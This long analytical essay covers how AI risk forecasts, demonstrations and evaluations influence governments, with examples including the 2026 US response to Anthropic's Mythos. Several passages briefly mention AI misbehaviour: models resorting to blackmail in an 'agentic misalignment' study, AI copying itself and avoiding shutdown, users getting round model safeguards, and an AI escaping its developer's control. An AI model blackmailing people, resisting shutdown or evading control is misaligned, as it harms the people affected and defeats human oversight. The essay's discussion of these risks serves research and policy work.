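Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests that forecasters can learn. When AI progress sped up in 2024, he assumed it might slow down again and set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve, because when scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors at the end of 2025.

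Errors that are consistently in the same direction should also be easy to reduce. If forecasters were using all the evidence they had, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. But Sarma and colleagues note that when a large survey asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the median answer moved 13 years earlier between surveys a year apart. Estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. Forecasters who discounted the predictions of AI company leaders as hype ignored useful evidence too. Todd found that those leaders, who can see models before release, were only a little too optimistic.

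There may be a limit to how accurate forecasts can become. In the 2022 tournament, skilled forecasters individually did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but even the medians did not clearly beat the formula. The formula had an advantage, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. AI also seems to be harder to forecast than most subjects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier contest on Metaculus, reports an average score of 0.701 (higher is better) for the contest's questions, compared with 2.17 for all the platform's resolved questions of that type. Forecasters there underestimated test scores and overestimated growth in computing power, so raising every forecast would not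 have helped.

Both readings are partly right. The methods that have improved forecasts so far, extending the trend and averaging many opinions, cost very little, and paying for more hours of expert judgement on top of them may add little. But extending a trend requires data, which cost money to collect. Epoch AI suggests that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had fewer good measurements to extend. Paying someone to record AI-assisted attacks consistently for five years might therefore improve forecasts of attacks more than paying for a larger panel would.

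Even with good data, forecasters won't foresee every change in the pace of AI progress. The AI Security Institute carefully measured the trend in AI hacking ability, and two new models still exceeded it within months. But AI forecasts have room to improve by more than the point or two of accuracy that some claim is left to gain, since forecasters have recently given chances of 10% or less to things that happened.

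### AI and biological weapons

Biology offers the clearest example of a forecast that could guide policy and of how badly a forecast's timing can fail. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each participant estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached a given capability by early 2026.

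One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. In others, AI enabled a share of non-experts to make live influenza virus. For those scenarios, the participants also considered two sets of safeguards. One would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models' weights private and prevent users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. The other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

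| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added in the influenza scenario, which is the kind of conditional forecast a minister can use. The reduction of 0.85 percentage points would avoid at least 850 deaths a year on average.

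The participants also estimated when AI would reach each capability, and most thought it would not match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government relying on the median date would have thought it had at least five years to pass a screening law. The newsletter readers made a similar error in early 2025, when they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, and it did.

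The experts' risk estimates remain useful even though the forecast date was wrong, because they depend on whether AI has the capability, not on when it arrives. Once a test showed that o3 had matched the virologists, anyone who trusted the experts could raise their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. This favours paying for frequent tests, with a plan made in advance for responding to each result.

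It will take much longer to find out whether 1.5% is right. If that were the true annual risk, there would still be an 86% chance of no such epidemic in ten years, compared with 97% if the risk were 0.3%. The experts may have known a lot about viruses but little about how many people want to release one. Even if an AI model scores well on a test, an attack would still need someone with the motive, materials and patience to succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes a simple model for converting test results into estimates of risk, based on historical cases and expert judgement, and notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers in particular.

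### Forecasting harm is a different job

Forecasters can predict a model's score on a test next year from its scores so far. To predict harm, they also have to know who will attack, whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and what defenders will fix in the meantime. Some of those things depend on politics, which forecasters have predicted less well. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by one of the people behind *AI 2027*, and found that its technical predictions held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

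In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert's estimate was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, about 12 times as high. If the experts are roughly right, a government could learn a lot about harm from a good forecast of capability, although the forecast would not be enough by itself. But nobody will be able to score most of these answers for years.

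Cybercrime is an exception, because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. They rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute are lower, at $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, and the trend covers only three years. Still, forecasters who underestimated AI progress by departing from the trend may be underestimating its harms in the same way. Losses in 2026 will be a first check, since the median forecasts for that year were $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, while the trend gives about $27 billion.

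### Can anyone check a forecast of catastrophe?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say these estimates have none of the usual justifications for a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, though nobody has seen it happen, because they understand the physics and have counted many smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

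The rest depends on forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't use track records to decide which forecasters to believe, because exaggerating tiny risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse.

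The figure of a trillion forecasts depends on the two people forecasting different events and on only one event in a hundred being rare enough to matter. If both forecast the same events, and every event had a true chance below 1%, about a thousand forecasts would be enough. A cyber agency that made monthly forecasts for hundreds of companies could collect that many quickly. Their argument is therefore much weaker for common, smaller threats than for extinction, where there will never be a thousand cases.

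The tournament's results support their main point. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions that have resolved and their views on long-term risks, so knowing who forecast best on the short-term questions would not settle who is right about extinction. But the same results undermine their advice that anyone who must choose between superforecasters and AI experts should give superforecasters more weight, because the experts did better on AI progress.

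They add that a government that restricts people's actions owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess isn't such a reason. They would prefer policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible, similar to no-regret measures. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader replied, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

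Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as test scores or economic effects, but they warn that a precise question can miss what people care about. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Because the question defined parity by performance in maths, physics and computer science exams, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

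In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that too few forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. The leading tests often become too easy for models within two years, and no independent researchers have checked the influential projections based on computing power. They still think that trends in computing power and investment are informative, and that comparing forecasts helps planners prepare for several futures.

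Money could fix many of these forecasting problems by paying for secret test questions, for outsiders to challenge the projections' assumptions, and for someone to compare old predictions with results. But forecasts of human extinction would still have no past cases to draw on.

### When good forecasts become cheap

Until recently, a good forecast needed skilled people. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can now do much of this work.

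The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions its software generates from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In an earlier round, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The difference between superforecasters and the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind was small enough that it could be chance. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

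The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams, and that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but an outside analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), supports its second point. It calculated that by 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, and that none had reliably beaten the market price they were given. This doesn't show that people are better than AI systems, but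 it does mean that a high rank on market questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions that have no market, such as whether one water company's pumps will stop.

Metaculus compares AI with people who are forecasting now. In its summer 2026 results, published on 1 December, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new gap is far too small to rule out luck, although four of the professionals individually beat every bot. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

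On ordinary short-term questions, AI forecasts as well as the best people, or nearly as well, and costs much less. Alexander thinks it is an open question whether AI is as good at conditional forecasts. The tests also provide little evidence about how well it predicts rare attacks.

Cheaper, more accurate forecasts would make responsiveness more valuable. Suppose AI raised the national cyber agency's hit rate from 70% to 80% and cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%, at almost no cost. In the earlier model, acting on every warning would then be worth $29,800 a year to the water company instead of $20,000. Making the company ten percentage points more likely to act on a warning would add $2,980 a year instead of $2,000. The agency could also afford a separate forecast for every company, which would give each board a more specific reason to act than a national average does.

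Commercial AI forecasting systems also weaken one argument for subsidising accuracy. A grant that pays people to produce probabilities the agency could get from such a system for a few dollars would add almost nothing. The case for paying to collect data those systems can't find on the internet is as strong as before, perhaps stronger, because each new data set now improves forecasts that many more people can afford. Businesses are unlikely to supply this data themselves, since those that have suffered attacks rarely want to publish the details and a forecasting start-up gains little from spending years tracking whether safeguards worked.

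Independent forecasting may also need a subsidy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Two of the leading entries on ForecastBench come from xAI and Google DeepMind, which also build the models whose dangers a government would want to forecast. A regulator could use their systems to predict floods or elections without much worry. But it would need another source, or at least a way to check the answer, before relying on one of them to predict how dangerous the same company's next model will be.

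## Can better forecasts create the agreement that makes institutions act?

People who favour paying for forecasts can accept that the main limit is how institutions respond. If institutions fail to act because the people who run them aren't convinced, a convincing forecast would create the political will that others want to fund directly. In the water company's case, a better hit rate would be worth as much as raising will directly even if it raised will only slightly, but forecasts may not do even that.

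### Why Miles Brundage changed his mind

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, and he has taken both sides of this argument. In 2022 he thought people were putting too much effort into estimating when human-level AI would arrive. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but knowing this in advance had not helped them prepare much. Somebody still had to study each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had paid no attention to the earlier projections. He also thought that many good policies did not depend on exactly when human-level AI would arrive.

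By October 2024, when he left OpenAI, Brundage had changed his view of forecasting. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had come to think most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, and that someone has to explain credibly why it is.

Brundage's two positions can be reconciled. If he would recommend the same law whether advanced AI is five or fifteen years away, a better forecast won't change his recommendation. It may still be very useful to a minister who would pass the law only if advanced AI is five years away.

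He expected this effect from measurements of what AI models can do, extrapolations from those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would change, not from just any forecast. He also admitted that forecasting might become very rigorous while policy still moved slowly. Leaving appealed to him partly because people often dismiss the AI industry's claims of urgency as hype. He knew he would lose access to some information about the newest systems, and accepted slightly worse evidence in return for being easier to believe.

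### Can outsiders make officials feel urgency?

Konrad Seifert, who writes about AI and diplomacy, thinks that pressing urgency on officials can backfire. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, he describes someone who wanted to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years, citing scenarios such as *AI 2027* and letters from eminent scientists. Seifert says officials constantly hear such appeals from advocates of dozens of causes. They can't investigate them all, so they take their priorities from two to five close confidants, or perhaps from a team of 15 to 50 people. These teams assume that outsiders are missing something, and most change course only after a shock. He thinks an outsider gets further by being patient and useful, for instance by helping with whatever an official needs to get approved next week.

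Seifert gives no data, and his numbers look like rough guesses. But his account agrees with the research on conflict warnings, in which seasoned insiders were often the most persuasive. He also thinks many key officials lack a clear picture of the threats and possible solutions, and that forecasts in the form of detailed scenarios would help. His approach is slow and hard to expand, though, because each adviser can earn the trust of only a few officials.

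Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, objects for a different reason. She thinks people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, so they should now be working on solutions. In her view, a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile. She grants that a good estimate can help with outreach, but she thinks predicted dates often frighten people or lead them to quibble over the date instead of facing the evidence.

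Elmore may be right about people who already share her view. One critic replied that most of the people who could make the important decisions do not share it, and that forecasts grounded in data had already brought the issue to governments' attention. Elmore answered that leaders will listen more once the public takes the risk seriously. Both accept that leaders need convincing, but they disagree about whether forecasts are a good way to do it.

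### Does a good record earn trust?

People should come to listen to a forecaster who is often right. The US intelligence agencies' prediction market mostly failed to gain trust this way over ten years, partly because few people knew its track record.

When a danger is rare, recipients can't judge the forecaster from their own experience. At the rates in the earlier example, a water company would receive a warning about once every four years and a correct one about once every fourteen, so most of its board would have retired before the company could tell a good agency from a bad one. Across 100 such companies, the agency would issue about 25 warnings a year, of which about seven would be correct, and it could publish a useful record within a few years at very little cost. The record would also show that most warnings were false, so the agency would have to explain why a company should act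 on a 28% chance.

A good record on other questions may be little evidence of how well someone forecasts catastrophes, as the 2022 tournament showed. The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected forecasts about AI that will resolve by 2030. It leaves open how much anyone should trust the estimate of the risk by 2100 from whichever side proves more accurate on them.

### Can experts reach agreement?

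Another hope is that a shared assessment will narrow disagreement among experts, so that governments hear one message. The *International AI Safety Report* attempts this. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier to agree on a text. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of that risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

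It is encouraging that such people could work on one document. But it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of anyone involved, and nobody seems to have measured whether writing or reading it brought people closer to agreement. The list of countries that nominated panellists includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

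The Forecasting Research Institute measured the effect of structured debate in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about that risk. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

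The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. In percentage points the gap shrank by a fifth, but the higher estimate was still 167 times the lower one. Many participants said the arguments were not what changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. The larger 2022 tournament had ended in much the same way, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

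The 2023 experiment was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. An official who has never thought about the subject may be easier to persuade. Scholars in other fields also report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had worked with an intellectual opponent on a joint project said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had only each other's arguments to consider.

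The AI forecasters also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close the gap between the two groups by only about 5% on average. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics typically gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many other abilities mattered much less to both groups, so even perfect forecasts of these would have done little to bring them together.

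People can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. Suppose sceptics and worried experts both value the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, a little less than the world's yearly output, and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should be willing to spend up to $12 billion on the precaution, and a worried expert who puts it at 20% should be willing to spend up to $2 trillion. Both should support the precaution if it costs $5 billion. This supports Elmore's case that enough is already known, although the two groups might also disagree about whether the precaution would work.

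### What happens when people hear that experts agree?

Even if experts rarely change one another's minds, other people might act when they hear what experts think. Climate researchers have studied this the most. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 1,104 Americans. Its theory is that people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, which then increases their support for action.

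Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group read a different message. The table gives the effects as $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts $d$ into a rank, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

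| Outcome | Effect ($d$) | Share of the control group that the average reader of the message exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

The message improved people's knowledge of what scientists think, but it barely changed their own beliefs and did not directly increase their support for action. Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis made no difference. Većkalov and colleagues also cite two earlier reviews that combined many experiments. These found a similarly large effect on people's estimates of scientific agreement (0.56) and small effects on their own beliefs and worry (0.09 to 0.12).

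A single message to online volunteers is a weak treatment, and years of repetition might have more effect. The message also worked better on people who had not heard it before, so it might work better for AI, which is a newer subject. Ministers may react differently from the public because they have staff to examine the evidence and stronger reasons to resist an expensive conclusion.

AI experts often have no consensus that a campaign could report. They disagree so widely about the chance of extinction that claiming they agree would be misleading. Experts and superforecasters are closer together on biological and cyber threats, so an honest message about agreement is more feasible for those.

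### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also affect people who haven't changed their minds, by showing them what others are likely to believe. A minister may privately favour a rule but refuse to propose it alone. If a respected forecast is widely reported, the minister knows that colleagues have seen it too and can expect more support. The evidence for this effect is thin. In the 2023 experiment, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their views on AI risk, but the participants were only predicting their own reactions.

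Shared expectations can also do harm. Brundage notes that AI developers cut corners partly because they assume their rivals will and can't check whether they do. A widely believed forecast that developers will race recklessly could therefore encourage them to do so.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the chance of an attack on a water supply is 20% if the national cyber agency publishes nothing. Every ten points of published probability lead companies to take precautions that lower the chance by five points. If the agency publishes a probability $q$, the true chance becomes

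$$p(q) = 0.2 - 0.5\,q.$$

An agency that publishes a 20% chance of an attack will see attacks in only 10% of such cases, and people will think it exaggerates. The only forecast that matches the outcome is $q = 0.2/1.5$, or about 13.3%. But publishing that forecast leaves the chance of an attack at 13.3% instead of 10%, so it protects fewer people even though it looks accurate.

The agency can avoid this dilemma by publishing a conditional forecast of a 20% chance if companies take no further precautions. That is honest and still gives companies a reason to act. But once they act, nobody can score the forecast, so the agency loses some of its chance to build a track record.

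### What moved the US government in 2026?

The change in US policy on the most capable AI models is a useful test because officials who had resisted oversight began to want some. In October 2025, Anthropic was warning that AI could threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

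In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. Three days after its release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell hastily convened finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks (GZERO Media, *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*). Vice President JD Vance, alarmed by a White House briefing, told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) traced the administration's response to that call.

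President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies the order by citing new national security concerns raised by "advanced AI capabilities" and mentions no forecast. The order directed agencies to strengthen their own networks and develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It also directed them to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

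Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government believed it had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the concern.

Both measures therefore followed evidence of what existing models could do. An order's text may not list everything that influenced it, but news reports give the same explanation. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, attributed the reversal to concern about Mythos and about AI's hacking abilities more broadly. Officials acted when a measured capability made the danger seem urgent. This counts against the hope that a more accurate probability would move a government,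 but it fits Brundage's later view quite well.

Forecasting deserves some credit too. Vance was worried about attacks that had not yet happened, so he was predicting harm from a demonstrated ability, though without a probability or a date. Earlier concern about future models had also led the government to build some of the capacity officials now needed. The Biden administration set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and by May 2026 its renamed successor had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. Unlike Anthropic's earlier warnings, Mythos was a demonstration, but it also differed from them by posing a specific threat to banks and other companies that officials already wanted to protect. A precise forecast from a trusted source might have worked just as well.

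### Who gets believed?

The same events show how much credibility can depend on personal access. Amazon raised its concerns with Bessent, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. One source told Axios that companies trusted him as "a sober actor" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). His concern about banks also reached the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy. Meanwhile, CSIS noted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order gave only consulting roles to the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise.

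Personal access to a leader can also outweigh good evidence. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, had telephoned him that morning. Mythos's capabilities had not changed since the day before. Sacks did not deny that it was powerful, but he thought the danger manageable if everyone used AI to strengthen their defences. Critics of the draft also feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory and help China to catch up. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, three times as long as the version Trump signed.

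Conviction did not lead to quick action either. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had privately complained that progress was too slow, and that the response to Mythos had set off a dispute over who was in charge.

Demonstrations can also mislead officials who have nothing to compare them with. Security experts doubted that the method behind the 12 June directive had revealed anything special about Anthropic's models. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* reports that Alex Stamos, a security executive, said other models could already find the same kind of vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no restriction like this. The government lifted the directive in less than three weeks, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos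 sends mixed signals* (2026) treats as a sign of volatile policy. If officials had first run the same test on several companies' models, they would have known whether the finding justified singling out Anthropic.

### Should funders pay for demonstrations instead?

A funder who wants to create political will should probably pay for demonstrations and evaluations before more probability forecasts. Some advocates already rely on them. In *Best practices already exist*, one writes that most of the team's presentations to policymakers featured a paper on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models resorted to blackmail in invented office scenarios. This shows that advocates find the paper useful, but not that any policymaker acted on it.

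Money is usually better spent on evaluations than on demonstrations, which show only that something can happen. An evaluator runs the same test on many models, reports how often each succeeds and repeats the test when new models appear. The results can persuade a sceptical official, and forecasters can use them to extend the trend. But government evaluators in the US depend on AI companies for much of their access, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, worries that the administration wants to use evaluations as a political tool. Both sides might find independent evaluators easier to believe.

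Evidence of an existing ability also arrives late. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, so they would finish about four months after Mythos appeared. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would have grown by about 80% by then. Passing a law or training enough engineers to protect every water company takes longer than setting up a voluntary scheme, so someone has to use a forecast to persuade officials before the dangerous model exists.

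The remaining option is the one Brundage recommended, which is to show officials what today's models can do and then where the trend leads. Nobody yet knows how much the forecast adds to the demonstration. A randomised trial like the one Eva Vivalt is planning could measure this if some officials saw only a demonstration and others also saw a forecast.

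## What does money spent on responsiveness buy?

Critics of forecasting ask its supporters to name a decision that a forecast improved. People who would rather pay for staff, legal powers or advocacy should likewise have to show that this spending averts harm. Nobody has shown this convincingly for AI threats. The most useful measurements come from flood relief, where aid agencies have tied money to forecasts.

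### What do AI testing bodies achieve?

Britain and the United States each pay a small group of specialists to test the most capable AI models. The British group, the AI Security Institute, says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also gets access to leading models before release and priority on publicly funded supercomputers.

The American group went by the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* arrives at about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year loan. On that count the British institute has almost six times the money, and more than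 three times the staff. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also makes grants in this field.)

Neither body can order a developer to do anything, so their influence depends on what they find and who listens. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI's larger budget probably contributed to that difference, but AISI also has unusually good connections. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Giving CAISI six times as much money would not give it similar connections.

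Finding a vulnerability is an output, like having a forecast cited in a newspaper. It averts harm only if the developer fixes the vulnerability and an attacker would otherwise have used it before anyone else noticed. Nobody seems to have estimated how often that happens. The evidence of benefit is still somewhat better than for crowd forecasts, because testers tell the developer about a specific fault that it can repair.

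Government spending on AI security is also hard to divide between forecasting and response. The security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to £415 million. They include an extra £120 million for AISI (over an unstated period), £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These three items, about 70% of the total, go to organisations whose main job is to find dangers. That may be a good choice, but it will produce more warnings, and the engineers who act on them will also need funding.

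### Capacity that a government built and then sidelined

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, its staff were bracing for dismissals, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The commerce secretary re-established it as CAISI that June. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, says its tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards.

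In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and ABC News reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

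In June, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. The ban may not have been complete, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Officials can still use unpublished results, but outsiders can't use them to check the centre's work or extend a trend.

Through all this the centre kept some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, and they went on testing. They seem to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government acted against it in June. Yet Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. A donor could not have fixed this by funding more staff, because the government hardly used the expertise it already had.

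The centre's task force on testing AI for national security did grow. It began with six departments and agencies and had participants from more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST. Capacity may survive a change of government more easily when other agencies rely on it.

A law could also protect the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with this budget the centre could do much the same as now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

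A more ambitious House bill would provide $300 million over three years and allow salaries above the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Higher pay would help. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in July that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. But the bill would also override state AI laws, so Democrats and many AI safety advocates opposed it. An organisation that campaigned for the larger budget would have had to decide whether the centre was worth more than the state laws.

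The return on advocacy for public funding depends partly on how long the money is used for its intended purpose. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a $1 million campaign raised the chance of an extra $10 million a year for six years by five percentage points. The expected gain would be $3 million of public spending. If there were also a 30% chance each year, starting with the first, that the government permanently turned the centre to other purposes, the extra money would fund the intended work for an average of only 2.1 years. The expected gain would then fall to about $1 million, the same as the donation. The five-point increase would be as hard to verify as the Forecasting Research Institute's influence on AI companies, and neither estimate of the gain measures how much harm the spending would avert.

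### Plans, hotlines and drills

Testing is only one part of being ready. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to three possible emergencies: an AI system escaping its developer's control, the theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its recommendations include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, government auditors inside AI companies, a response plan with set triggers for each kind of emergency, and regular drills.

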